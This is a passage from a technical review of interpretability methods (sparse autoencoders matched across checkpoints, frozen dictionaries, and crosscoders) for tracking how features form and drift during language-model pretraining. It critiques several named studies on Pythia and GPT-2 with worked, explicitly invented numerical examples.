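A unit that shifts keeps its number but no longer represents the same feature. The shift from "ignorance" to "Function" therefore doesn't show that the model turned one feature into the other. The model may still have an "ignorance" direction that another unit now represents, or that the dictionary no longer includes. Maintaining is easier to interpret because the unit's number and firing pattern both stay the same.

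Two smaller observations fit gradual learning better. At step 0, one unit responded to "firm" in both "a firm threat" and "the US firm", but by the end it responded only to companies. Another unit ended up responding to "utilize", "utilized" and "utilizing". The activations for such variants usually start in separate clusters, and training gradually brings them together. A plural-noun feature would have to form in much the same way.

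### Single-token features in random networks

Because token-level features exist at step 0, an SAE can isolate a feature before the model has learned anything. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained SAEs on trained Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, on the same models at step 0, and on copies in which they replaced the trained weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance.

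To score a unit, the team had a language model explain it from examples, then use the explanation to judge whether highlighted tokens in other examples activated the unit. In many settings, units from random networks scored about as well as those from trained ones. As a control, the team gave every token a new random vector each time it occurred, and scores fell to near chance. So most of what the random networks had preserved was the identity of each token.

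A random network can preserve it because multiplying by a random matrix doesn't destroy sparse structure. If an input is $x = Dz$, where the columns of $D$ are directions and only a few of the strengths in $z$ are nonzero, then

$$Wx = (WD)\,z$$

The directions have changed, but the same short list of strengths still describes the input, and an SAE can look for it. Real layers are nonlinear, and in toy experiments Heap and colleagues found signs that random nonlinear layers may also create sparse structure. They left open whether preserving the input's sparse structure or creating new structure matters more in transformers.

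The units from random networks differed from the trained ones in how many tokens they covered. Heap and colleagues measured this with the entropy of a unit's activation across tokens,

$$H = -\sum_v p_v \log_2 p_v$$

where $p_v$ is the share of the unit's total activation that falls on token $v$. A unit that responds only to "keys" has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that responds equally to eight plural nouns has 3. In the trained models entropy rose from layer to layer. In the random ones it was generally lower and didn't rise with depth.

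As with a probe, a high score is therefore evidence of learning only if it clearly beats the step-0 baseline. The "information" unit at step 0 indicates that the text contains that word. Heap and colleagues do not claim that SAEs find nothing more in trained models, and the gap between trained and random scores was wider in Pythia 70M than in the largest model. They also found that the re-randomized copies often resembled the trained networks more than the step-0 networks did, possibly because weights change size during training. An SAE's metrics could therefore shift over the first checkpoints just because the weights have grown.

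### A measure of formation

To follow concept-level features as they form, Xu and colleagues take the examples that activate a unit most strongly at the final checkpoint, typically 25 of them. They run the same examples through each earlier checkpoint and measure how similar the activations are:

$$M_i(t) = \overline{\cos}\,(\text{pairs of examples of feature } i) - \overline{\cos}\,(\text{random pairs})$$

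Both terms are averages at step $t$. With 25 examples there are 300 pairs. The following invented figures use only three examples of a plural-noun feature:

| Checkpoint | keys–cats | keys–houses | cats–houses | Mean | Random pairs | $M$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Middle | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| End | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.50 |

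Subtracting the average similarity of random pairs matters because activations often share a large common component, which makes every pair look similar, but it can also hide features. Early in the training of the smaller GPT-2 model, random pairs reached a cosine close to 1. If random pairs average 0.98, no feature can score above 0.02, and the team's curves dipped accordingly. Tracking was also less reliable around that point. Only one of the models had this problem severely.

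Token-level features scored high from step 0 and stayed fairly level. Each feature's examples contain the same token, often in similar contexts, so even a random network gives them similar activations. Concept-level features rose gradually. Comparing the SAE's feature strengths instead of the raw activations gave much the same pattern, as did replacing cosine similarity with measures of how many active units two examples share.

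As with average accuracy, many sudden changes can produce a gradual curve. Suppose each of the 25 examples joins the cluster abruptly, at a different time, and only pairs inside the cluster are similar. After 10 examples have joined, 45 of the 300 pairs are similar, and the measure has reached 15% of its final value. After 20 it has reached 63%. Features that grow gradually can also start at about the same time. In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2026) fitted one shared dictionary to many checkpoints and found that most features begin to form around a specific point.

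### Choosing the examples at the end

Because the examples come from the final checkpoint, the measure tends to show features building up towards their final form. A feature that existed at step 10,000 and later disappeared has no unit in the final dictionary, so it gets no curve. If "ignorance" did lose its direction, a curve for the final "Function" unit couldn't show it.

Choosing the tokens at the last checkpoint also makes some increase in their similarity likely, even if no feature forms. If the activations of a million tokens were pure noise, redrawn at every checkpoint, the 25 tokens furthest along a chosen direction at the last checkpoint would resemble one another at that checkpoint and no other. Their average cosine similarity there would be only about 0.02 if the noise were spread evenly over 1,000 dimensions, but about 0.27 if it effectively filled just 50. Real activations are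 usually far from evenly spread, so the effect may not be negligible.

This doesn't account for the main result, because in the noise example the similarity appears only at the last checkpoint, while the curves for real concept-level features climb over a large part of training. But the final point is probably too high compared with the rest. Researchers could check this by also choosing examples at an intermediate checkpoint and following them both forward and backward through training, or by using labels to fix the examples in advance, as they do for a probe.

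### Drift, or a turn of the whole space

Xu and colleagues then asked whether a feature's direction stops changing when its meaning does. They compared each decoder vector with the same unit's vector at the final checkpoint. The cosine similarities were widely spread and mostly low early on, rose rapidly in the middle of training, and levelled off near 1. Plots of individual decoder vectors showed that many kept moving after the unit's firing pattern had become stable. Xu and colleagues concluded that directions drift after features have formed.

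These cosines can't distinguish features that move separately from a space that turns as a whole. Take the two directions from the earlier example, "plural" at $(1, 0)$ and "animal" at $(0.2, 0.98)$, and let those be their final positions. Suppose that at an earlier checkpoint the whole plane was turned by 60 degrees. The plural direction was then $(0.5, 0.87)$ and the animal direction $(-0.75, 0.66)$. The table compares this with a case in which only the plural direction was different:

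| Difference at the earlier checkpoint | Plural: cosine with final | Animal: cosine with final | Plural–animal cosine, earlier | Plural–animal cosine, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole plane turned by 60° | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Only plural turned by 60° | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.95 | 0.20 |

The drift measurement for the plural feature is 0.5 in both cases. In the first, the two features already overlap exactly as they will at the end. In the second, they are almost indistinguishable at the earlier checkpoint, and the model later learns to separate them.

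The wide spread of cosines that Xu and colleagues observed doesn't rule out a rotation shared by all features. In two dimensions, a shared rotation would give every feature the same cosine, but in a thousand dimensions it can turn some planes a long way and leave others unchanged.

Several comparisons would remove the effect:

- Researchers can find the single rotation that best maps the activations at one checkpoint onto those at another, a calculation called Procrustes alignment. They apply it to the decoder vectors and measure the angle that remains.
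- They can compare the angles between features at one checkpoint with the angles between the same features at another.
- They can ignore directions and compare firing patterns on the same text. *Features have life history. And we should care* (2026) pairs units this way, accepting a match only if the correlation is at least 0.5. This reveals whether a feature persists, but says nothing about whether it moved.

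The cosines behind the drift claim include no such correction. This matters in practice because *Polymorphism Is Rotation* found that a single rotation accounted for much, but not all, of the mismatch between two checkpoints of Pythia 70M. Individual directions therefore probably move somewhat too, but how much of the drift in Pythia 410M this explains is unknown. The formation measure doesn't have this problem because it compares activations within one checkpoint, and a rotation leaves the cosine between every pair of activations unchanged.

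### Inheritance as a source of continuity

Starting each SAE from the previous one could also distort the results. Xu and colleagues were concerned that the early SAEs might use up the dictionary's capacity on token-level features, leaving later SAEs too little room for new concepts. To check this, they ran the series backwards, retraining the final SAE on earlier and earlier checkpoints. The formation measure and the cosines followed the same overall course.

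That is reasonable evidence against the capacity explanation, but it doesn't settle whether inheritance creates continuity, because the backward series inherits too. If a short round of retraining leaves most units near their starting positions, neighbouring SAEs will look alike whichever end the series starts from. The last SAE in the forward series reached much the same reconstruction error and sparsity as one trained from scratch on the final checkpoint, but this doesn't settle the question either, since two equally good dictionaries can contain different features.

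Retraining an SAE can also move its decoder vectors. *Null-step control for SAE feature drift* describes a test for this, designed for fine-tuning. The test retrains the SAE with the same recipe on activations from an unchanged model, so any movement comes from the retraining. How much this matters depends on whether the movements accumulate. If each of 56 retrainings turned a decoder vector by 5 degrees in a fresh random direction, the vector would end up about 36 degrees from where it started, even if the model never changed. If the vector instead varied slightly around one best position, it would stay close to where it started.

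So inheriting weights could make directions look too stable, and retraining could make them look too mobile. Retraining the SAE on an unchanged model at each stage would measure the effect of retraining. To measure the effect of inheritance, researchers need SAEs that start from fresh random weights at each checkpoint, and some way to match their units.

### A final dictionary applied to earlier checkpoints

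Another way to keep each feature's number the same across checkpoints is to train one SAE and use it unchanged on all of them. Sawmya, Adler and Shavit (2025), in *The Birth of Knowledge*, trained an SAE on the final checkpoint of Pythia 12B and applied it to 25 checkpoints, starting from step 0. Their inputs were 26,074 exam-style multiple-choice questions from MMLU and MMLU-Pro. They used only the activation at each question's last token.

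The SAE was unusually small, with 512 units for a space of 5,120 dimensions, and it allowed only one active unit per question. A language model labelled each unit, and the team kept those whose labels were wrong on at most one of ten test examples. They then assigned units to nine subjects by comparing the labels with the subjects' names.

Fewer than 3% of the concepts were active during the first 1,000 steps. The share rose by 19.4 percentage points at step 5,000 and by 17.5 between steps 10,000 and 20,000. It then fell by 31.8 points. Between steps 30,000 and 40,000 it rose by 55.9 points, and it passed 99% by the end. Physics, mathematics, economics, law and philosophy had some active concepts from the start, while history, biology, chemistry and business had none until about step 10,000.

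A fixed dictionary cannot adjust when feature directions rotate between checkpoints. In the example above, "keys" has the activation $(3, 0)$ at the end of training and $(1.5, 2.6)$ at the earlier checkpoint. If the SAE detects each feature by projecting onto its final direction, the plural unit scores 1.5 and the animal unit 2.85 at the earlier checkpoint. Only one unit may be active, so the SAE activates the animal unit for "keys" and misses the plural feature, even though that feature is present.

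Sawmya and colleagues used Procrustes alignment to compare models of different sizes but describe no such step between checkpoints. That may be a problem, because *Learning to Read Out* reports that an SAE fitted to the final readout matrix of Pythia 160M reconstructed that matrix well but failed on early checkpoints. The low figures before step 5,000 may therefore mean that the concepts hadn't formed, or that they had formed in other directions. Sawmya and colleagues suggest that the 31.8-point fall may have occurred because the representations reorganised or because optimisation temporarily became less effective. A temporary turn away from the final directions could produce the same fall without any loss of knowledge.

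The difference between subjects depends on very few units. History has only three, so its share of active concepts can only be 0, 33, 67 or 100%, and any rise looks like a burst. One unit, labelled "Logical and Mathematical Concepts", counts towards all five early subjects and none of the four late ones. If that unit alone was active at step 0, it would be enough to create the early group.

Pooling activations across checkpoints is a partial remedy. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* trained one SAE on activations from the base model and all its later checkpoints, then froze it. The dictionary can include directions that matter only at early checkpoints. But each unit still has one fixed direction, so a feature whose direction changes a lot would need several units, and would look like one feature disappearing while another formed.

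### Separate dictionaries for a bilingual model

Inaba, Inui and colleagues (2025), in *How LLMs Learn*, compared the kinds of SAE units found at six checkpoints instead of tracking individual features. They studied a 1.8-billion-parameter model trained mainly on English and Japanese. At steps 10, 100, 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and 988,240, they trained a new SAE with 32,768 units on the middle layer's activations for Wikipedia text. Because each SAE fits its own checkpoint, a rotation of the activation space between checkpoints doesn't prevent it from finding a feature.

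They classified every unit by language, using the texts that activated it most. A unit counted as English or Japanese if at least 90% of its text was in that language, and as mixed otherwise. They also read the examples for the first 100 units in each dictionary and judged whether each unit responded to one token, to a shared meaning, or to nothing recognisable.

Early in training, most units were mixed and responded to apparently random fragments. By the middle checkpoints, more units were specific to one language and one token, such as "known" or the Japanese word for equipment. Towards the end, the share of mixed units rose again, but these units often had a meaning shared by both languages. One responded to passages that define a term, and another to descriptions of a substance's colour, smell or state. Inaba and colleagues concluded that the model learned each language separately before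 connecting the two, and learned individual tokens before concepts.

The second conclusion fits SAE-Track, but the results from early checkpoints don't. Xu and colleagues found clear token-level features at step 0, while in the bilingual model such features became common only later. Depth may explain some of the difference. The studies looked at layer 4 of one 24-layer model and layer 12 of another, and a token's identity may fade as it passes through more random layers. Architecture may matter too. Xu and colleagues saw more scattered activations at initialization in Stanford's GPT-2 models than in Pythia, which they attributed to the initialization scheme and the architecture. How much an SAE can find at step 0 probably depends on the network as well as the text.

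The timing is also coarse. The first five checkpoints are spaced tenfold apart in step number, so a change between steps 10,000 and 100,000 could have happened anywhere from 1% to 10% of the way through training. The labels for meaning come from only 100 units per checkpoint. If 30 of them are concept-level, the estimated share has a margin of error of about 9 percentage points, before allowing for disagreement about what counts as a concept.

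The mixed category has a different weakness because it contains both the random units of step 10 and the bilingual units of the final checkpoint. Its share falls and rises again while its contents change completely, and it takes a human reader to tell the two kinds of unit apart. Because the six dictionaries are unconnected, Inaba and colleagues also can't say where the bilingual units came from. The unit for definitions might be an English feature that later extended to Japanese, a merger of two features, or a new feature.

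## Independently trained autoencoders matched across checkpoints

Researchers can instead train each checkpoint's SAE from new random weights, so that it doesn't inherit the previous SAE's dictionary, and then pair up units across checkpoints. If they pair units by which inputs activate them rather than by direction, rotating the whole activation space doesn't affect the pairing. But two SAEs trained from different random weights differ even when the model hasn't changed, so some features will seem to appear or disappear for reasons unrelated to the model's training.

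### Matching units by when they fire

Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Features have life history. And we should care*, applied this method to Pythia 160M and 410M. They trained separate SAEs for four layers of each model at steps 0, 1,000, 10,000, 40,000, 80,000, 120,000 and 143,000. They then ran the same 20,000 tokens through every checkpoint and calculated the correlation between each unit $u$ at one checkpoint and each unit $v$ at the next:

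$$r(u,v) = \frac{\sum_s (a_u(s) - \bar{a}_u)(a_v(s) - \bar{a}_v)}{\sqrt{\sum_s (a_u(s) - \bar{a}_u)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_s (a_v(s) - \bar{a}_v)^2}}$$

Here $a_u(s)$ is the unit's strength on token $s$, and $\bar{a}_u$ is its average strength. The Hungarian algorithm finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total correlation, and the team accepted a pair only if its correlation was at least 0.5.

A unit counted as alive if it was active on at least 0.5% of the tokens. A live unit with no match at the previous checkpoint counted as a birth, and one with no match at the next checkpoint counted as a death. An unbroken chain of matches formed a lineage, and a lineage present at four or more of the six checkpoints after step 0 was called a persistent carrier. At the end of training, 2,408 units were alive in Pythia 160M's four SAEs, about 1.2% of the total. The method therefore follows only features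 that are active fairly often, which would probably include a plural-noun feature but not a feature for one rare surname.

Births and deaths can also come from how an SAE divides a feature. Suppose a plural-noun unit is active on 1,000 of the 20,000 tokens, always at the same strength. If the next SAE covers these tokens with two units of 500 each, each has a 0.70 correlation with the old unit. One becomes its partner and the other counts as a birth. If the next SAE instead uses five units of 200 each, every correlation is 0.44, so the team would record one death and five births even if the model had not changed. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) describes a softer matching method, based on optimal transport, that can divide one unit's activity among several partners.

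### An early burst and about fifty carriers

Stecher and colleagues report that features form, disappear and reorganise about 40 times faster per step in the first 1,000 steps than afterwards. Much of this ratio could come from the spacing of the checkpoints. The first 1,000 steps contain one comparison between checkpoints, and the remaining 142,000 contain five. If every comparison found the same number of new features, only because each new SAE differed from the last, the rate per step would still fall by a factor of 142/5, or about 28.

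The counts themselves are better evidence that turnover slowed. The team weighted each birth by the number of tokens on which the new feature was active. In Pythia 160M, the weighted total fell from 1.29 million in the first interval to 154,000 in the second and 91,000 in the last four combined.

Only 51 lineages in Pythia 160M and 49 in Pythia 410M qualified as persistent carriers. Of these, 73% and 59% respectively were present by step 1,000, when the smaller model's loss was still above 5 nats, compared with about 2.9 at the end. The definition partly guarantees an early start because it requires a carrier to be present at four checkpoints, which is impossible for a feature that forms at step 80,000, even if it never changes again. The paper also reports that the early share rises to 100% when a carrier must be present at all six checkpoints, but this is true by definition because step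 1,000 is one of the six.

Features that fired on a wide variety of tokens lasted longest. In Pythia 160M, 43% of the top quarter at step 1,000 survived to the end, compared with 0.6% of the bottom quarter. The model had 3,198 living features at step 1,000, so about 340 of the top quarter survived, yet the paper counts only 37 carriers that were present at every checkpoint from then on. These counts are hard to reconcile, and the stated definition of a carrier may leave out a criterion.

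The team also tried to predict which features at step 1,000 would become carriers, using only measures of how they fired. The predictor's AUC, the probability that it ranks a random future carrier above a random non-carrier, was 0.80 for Pythia 160M and 0.83 for Pythia 410M. Because carriers are so rare, most of the features it ranked highest still did not become carriers. Of the 37 features in Pythia 160M that it rated most likely to, only four did, which is nine times as many as expected from choosing at random. The predictor relied mainly on how broadly a feature fired, so it may partly have identified features that any SAE tends to find.

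### The cost of removing the carriers

To test whether the model depends on the carriers, Stecher and colleagues removed all of them at once, across all four layers, and measured how much the loss on the next token increased. The baseline was the loss with the SAEs' reconstructions in place of the real activations. For comparison, they removed similar numbers of two other kinds of feature:

- Non-persistent roots were, like the carriers, active in contexts that covered those of at least ten other features, but their lineages were too short to qualify.
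- Leaves covered the contexts of no other feature.

| Features removed | Pythia 160M: added loss in nats (95% interval) | Pythia 410M: added loss in nats (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent carriers | 0.90 (0.51 to 1.26) | 0.52 (0.48 to 0.56) |
| Non-persistent roots | 0.57 (0.27 to 0.90) | 0.14 (0.12 to 0.17) |
| Leaves | −0.01 (−0.17 to 0.12) | 0.24 (0.23 to 0.26) |

In Pythia 160M, the intervals for carriers and non-persistent roots overlap considerably. Treating the two estimates as independent gives a difference of 0.33 nats, with a 95% interval of roughly −0.16 to 0.82. The team used the same 32 passages for both groups, so a passage-by-passage comparison might narrow this interval, but the paper doesn't report one. The paper says carriers have about 91 times the effect of leaves, but this ratio isn't meaningful because the estimated effect of leaves is slightly negative and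 indistinguishable from zero.

In Pythia 410M, removing carriers clearly harms the model more than removing non-persistent roots, but so does removing leaves. A feature's place in this hierarchy therefore doesn't reliably indicate how much the model depends on it. The team matched the non-persistent roots to the carriers by layer and level in the hierarchy, but not by how often they fired, so removing carriers might do more harm simply because it alters more tokens.

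An appendix splits the 51 carriers in Pythia 160M by how confidently a language model could label them. Removing the 19 with low-confidence labels, which responded mainly to things like broken characters, markup, and fragments of Chinese, Japanese and Korean text, raised the loss by 0.91 nats. Removing the other 32 raised it by 0.001 nats. The paper claims that its result holds without the first group, but I can't see how that is consistent with these figures.

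The interval for the 19 is also wide, from 0.06 to 2.55 nats, so a few passages probably account for much of the effect.

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) suggests one possible reason. Some tokens produce enormous values in a few coordinates, and independently trained SAEs use different units to reconstruct them. Those units can dominate a ranking by importance. In Pythia 160M at the end of training, the largest such value at layer 5 was 290, while the average activation vector had a length of about 18. If some of the 19 carriers reconstruct these values, the large effect of removing carriers reflects a few extreme activations rather than a framework of early features.

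### Restoring an old direction

Stecher and colleagues also found that the carriers' firing patterns at step 1,000 already correlated strongly with their final ones, while their decoder vectors were close to random relative to the final vectors and aligned only gradually. They concluded that a feature's function settles before its direction. The way carriers were selected favours this result, because a lineage exists only if its firing pattern stays similar from one checkpoint to the next, but its direction does not have to.

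To measure how much the later change in direction matters, the team replaced each carrier's final decoder vector with its vector from step 1,000. This increased the loss by 0.96 nats in Pythia 160M and 0.61 in Pythia 410M, slightly more than removing the carriers did. They took this as evidence that refining the directions later in training accounts for most of the carriers' importance.

A change of coordinates would produce the same result. Suppose a feature has strength $a$ and final direction $d$, and the old direction $d'$ is at an angle $\theta$ to it, with both vectors of length 1. Setting the feature to zero leaves a squared error of $a^2$, while using the old direction leaves

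$$a^2\,\|d - d'\|^2 = a^2(2 - 2\cos\theta)$$

This is larger than $a^2$ whenever the angle exceeds 60 degrees, and it equals $2a^2$ at 90 degrees. If the whole space had rotated since step 1,000, the old vector would be wrong for the final model even if it had worked perfectly in the step-1,000 model.

Two controls would help separate these explanations. Researchers could apply Procrustes alignment to the old vectors before swapping them in. They could also swap in vectors from matching units of a second SAE trained on the final checkpoint, which would show how much damage comes from differences between SAEs alone.

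### How much data trained each SAE

Each SAE trained for 4,000 steps on batches of 64 activations, or 256,000 activations in total, though an appendix gives the total as 128,000. The SAEs for Pythia 160M had 49,152 units each, so even the larger figure amounts to about five activations per unit. Xu and colleagues used far more activations just to update SAEs that were already trained.

Some of the reconstructions were poor. At layer 11 of Pythia 160M at the end of training, replacing the real activations with the SAE's reconstruction harmed the model more than replacing them with their average. If the baseline for the joint removal includes this layer, the 0.90 nats were measured on a model that was already badly damaged. The team retrained that SAE on ten times as much data, but the number of live units only rose from 37 to 38, and the reconstruction did no better than the average. They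 reasonably concluded that more data alone would not fix this layer.

The appendix also reports a larger training budget for the SAEs and several replications with other random seeds. The number of carriers varied by at most 12% between seeds, and most carriers still appeared early. In every replication on Pythia 410M, removing carriers also harmed the model more than removing non-persistent roots. These checks show that the pattern recurs, but not that the same features do, because two runs could each yield about 50 carriers with none in common.

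### Different seeds, different features

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, measured how much two SAEs differ when the model stays the same. They trained two SAEs with 32,768 units on the output of one neuron layer in the finished Pythia 160M. Both SAEs saw the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and differed only in their random starting weights. A feature counted as shared if its encoder and decoder vectors both matched the same feature in the other SAE, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

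Only 42% of features were shared. Among nine SAEs, about 35% of the features in any one had no counterpart in the other eight. For SAEs with 131,000 units trained on Llama 3 8B, the shared proportion was 30%. Longer training increased the overlap, while larger dictionaries and more active units per token reduced it. SAEs with the older ReLU design overlapped more than TopK SAEs, which Stecher and colleagues used.

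At least one of the unmatched features was interpretable. It responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and an automated description of it predicted its activity well. An SAE can therefore miss an interpretable feature by chance. If the SAE at step 10,000 finds this feature and the one at step 40,000 misses it, the network will appear to have lost the feature between those steps, even if it hasn't.

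Giving every SAE the same seed makes their dictionaries look more alike than the activations require, so it doesn't solve the problem. Paulo and Belrose suspected that a shared seed had inflated the matches an earlier study found between layers of Gemma 2. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) gives a sense of the effect's size. After 200 million training activations, about 20% of features had a counterpart with a cosine above 0.9 in an SAE with a different seed. The figure was 30% for two SAEs with the same starting weights but a different data order, and it had been falling during training.

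### Unstable features in a stable subspace

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2 and counted a feature as reappearing in another run if it matched a feature there with a decoder cosine of at least 0.7. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. Most features reappeared in nearly all runs, while a smaller group, which they call unstable, reappeared in at most 5%. Whether a feature without a match is really missing from a run depends on the geometry.

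The unstable features occupied fewer dimensions than the stable ones, and the subspace they covered was similar from run to run. This can happen, for example, when activations are spread evenly around a circle. Three directions at 0, 120 and 240 degrees reconstruct them as well as three at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. The closest directions in the two dictionaries have a cosine of only 0.5, so none match, but both dictionaries span the same plane. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced the effect with synthetic data containing 80 features in general directions and 20 confined to one plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly in every run, while the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

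Some births and deaths are more believable than others. Unstable features were active less often than stable ones, on 0.18% of tokens compared with 0.44%, and they responded more often to fragments of words. Removing unstable features also damaged the model's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when the team removed four times as many. Stecher's broadly active carriers are therefore probably more reproducible than the average SAE feature. But this also makes the comparison between carriers and non-persistent roots harder to interpret. If lineages break mainly when an SAE fails to find a feature again, carriers will tend to be the features that SAEs find reliably, which matter more to the model's predictions anyway.

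The overlap between seeds also varies with the model and the dictionary size. In layer 7 of Pythia 160M, 6% of features were unstable with a dictionary of 16,384 units and 47% with 65,536. In a GPT-2 model with random weights, few features were stable. This casts doubt on Stecher's claim that about a third of the eventual carriers were already weakly active at step 0. It also means that a comparison between step 0 and step 1,000 should show many features appearing and disappearing, regardless of what the model has learned.

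### The limits of more data

More training data reduces the problem, but slowly. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million activations with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. For one TopK-style design on Pythia 160M, 1.7%, 8.4% and 14.9% of features had a close match in the reference by Paulo and Belrose's criterion. Stecher and colleagues used 256,000 activations, about a twentieth of the smallest training set in that comparison. They matched features by firing pattern at a correlation of 0.5, so these percentages don't carry over directly, but they give little reason to expect that 256,000 activations produce a repeatable dictionary.

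In many of Ghosh's settings, SAEs trained on 25 or 50 million activations reconstructed about as well as the reference, even though most of their features still lacked a close match. Ghosh's team also proved that SAEs trained on part of the data and on all of it converge to the same features as the data grow, if there is a single best dictionary (ignoring the order of its units) and training finds it. When Gerasimov and colleagues increased the training data from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the share of unstable features levelled off at about 8% instead of falling to zero. This suggests that at least one of the proof's conditions fails in practice.

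### Measuring persistence against a baseline

Researchers can correct for seed dependence by training a second SAE, with a different seed, on the same checkpoint. The match rate between the two shows how many features the method would recover if the model had not changed at all. Dividing by this baseline gives an estimate of persistence:

$$\text{persistence} = \frac{\text{match rate between checkpoints}}{\text{match rate between seeds at the later checkpoint}}$$

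Suppose, with invented figures, that 60% of features match between autoencoders that differ only in their random seed, and 45% match between autoencoders trained on two different checkpoints. Persistence is then $0.45/0.60 = 75\%$. Without this correction for reseeding, 55% of the features would seem to have disappeared, rather than 25%.

The baseline comes from the later checkpoint because the SAE there must recover the old features. To estimate how many features are new, researchers need the baseline from the earlier checkpoint. If SAEs trained with different seeds at step 0 matched on only 10% of features, about 90% of the features at step 1,000 would look new even if the model had contained them all from the start.

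A single baseline for all features can still mislead, since SAEs find some features much more reliably than others. The invented figures above could come from two equal groups:

| Features | Match between seeds | Match between checkpoints | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent half | 100% | 85% | 85% |
| Rare half | 20% | 5% | 25% |
| All together | 60% | 45% | 75% |

The average persistence of the two halves is 55%, but the pooled estimate is 75% because most of the matches come from the frequent features. Calculating a separate baseline for each group of features with similar frequency would avoid much of this error.

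Long lineages need a correction even more, because each match along the way can fail by chance. If each new SAE had a 60% chance of finding a given feature again, a feature that never changed after step 1,000 would have an unbroken lineage to the end only about 8% of the time ($0.6^5$). With a 98% chance, it would have one 90% of the time. A small set of carriers could therefore appear even if all the model's features had stopped changing. Comparing step 1,000 directly with step 143,000 would require only one match.

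Even a corrected match rate measures only whether two units fire on similar tokens or point in similar directions. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) recommends also checking whether removing each unit of a matched pair has the same effect on the model's output. Stecher's design requires 28 SAEs for one Pythia model. Using five seeds for each would raise that to 140, and each SAE would need far more than 256,000 activations. The amount of training required is one reason to fit a single shared dictionary to all the checkpoints instead.

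## Crosscoders: one shared dictionary for many checkpoints

A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder that takes activations from several sources at once and reconstructs all of them from a single list of feature strengths. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic developed it in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (2024) to follow features across a model's layers and to compare a model before and after fine-tuning. If the sources are checkpoints from one training run, each feature has the same index at every checkpoint, so researchers don't have to match features from separate dictionaries.

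### From the autoencoder to the crosscoder

Suppose researchers run the same text through several checkpoints, so that each token has one activation vector $x^t$ for every checkpoint $t$. Each checkpoint has its own encoder matrix. The crosscoder adds the encoders' outputs together to get one list of strengths $z$, then uses a separate decoder to rebuild each checkpoint's activation:

$$z = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_t W_{\text{enc}}^t x^t + b_{\text{enc}}\Big), \qquad \hat{x}^t = W_{\text{dec}}^t z + b_{\text{dec}}^t$$

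Column $i$ of $W_{\text{dec}}^t$, written $d_i^t$, is the direction of feature $i$ at checkpoint $t$. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_t \|x^t - \hat{x}^t\|^2 + \lambda \sum_t \sum_i z_i \,\|d_i^t\|$$

The penalty includes the decoder norm $\|d_i^t\|$ because the crosscoder could otherwise lower the penalty by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the decoder vectors, without making the description sparser.

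Lindsey and colleagues penalize the sum of the norms of a feature's decoder vectors, rather than the length of one long vector made by joining them. If a feature has norm 1 at one checkpoint, raising its norm at another from 0 to 0.1 adds 0.1 to the sum, but only about 0.005 to the joint length, $\sqrt{1^2 + 0.1^2}$. Penalizing the sum therefore pushes weak norms to zero much harder, which helps to separate out features that exist at only some checkpoints.

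A crosscoder treats a feature as the same at two checkpoints if it is active on the same tokens, even if its direction has changed. Each checkpoint has its own encoder and decoder, which can rotate with the activation space if the whole space rotates between checkpoints. This avoids the main problem with applying a frozen SAE to earlier checkpoints, which is that its directions are fixed.

### Why an absent feature gets a short decoder vector

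Consider one feature that has strength $z$ on each token where it is active. At some checkpoint, the model really adds a vector of length $sz$ to those tokens' activations. If the decoder vector has length $r$ and points the right way, the cost per token is

$$z^2(s - r)^2 + \lambda z r$$

This is smallest at $r = s - \lambda/(2z)$, or at zero if that number is negative. When the feature is absent, $s = 0$, and any nonzero decoder vector adds both error and penalty. The decoder norm therefore measures the feature's strength, minus a small amount due to the penalty.

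The invented plural-noun feature below has strength 2 on "keys", and $\lambda$ is 0.4, so the penalty takes 0.1 off each norm.

| Step | Vector the model adds to "keys" | True length per unit of strength | Decoder norm | Norm as a share of its maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 512 | (0.10, 0.13) | 0.08 | 0 | 0 |
| 2,000 | (0.60, 0.80) | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| 143,000 | (2.00, 0) | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1 |

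The crosscoder shows the feature growing after step 512 and its direction rotating by 53 degrees between step 2,000 and the end of training. The feature already exists weakly at step 512, but the crosscoder doesn't show it there because the penalty removed it.

Because $z$ is shared, the best decoder norm at an early checkpoint is roughly an average over all tokens where the feature is active. A smooth rise in the norm can therefore hide sudden changes for individual nouns, as with SAE-Track's formation measure.

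The height of the curve is arbitrary, because multiplying a feature's strengths by ten and dividing its decoder vectors by ten changes nothing else. Researchers therefore usually divide each feature's decoder norms by their maximum and compare only the shapes of the curves.

### Ge and colleagues' crosscoders for Pythia

Ge and colleagues (ICLR 2026) believe they were the first to use crosscoders to study training. They fitted crosscoders to a middle layer of Pythia 160M and of Pythia 6.9B, using 32 of the 154 checkpoints: all 20 before step 10,000 and 12 later ones. They trained each crosscoder on 800 million tokens. The largest one for Pythia 160M had 98,304 features, and the one for Pythia 6.9B had 32,768. Because a crosscoder has an encoder and a decoder for every checkpoint, the largest has about 4.8 billion weights, some 30 times as many as Pythia 160M itself.

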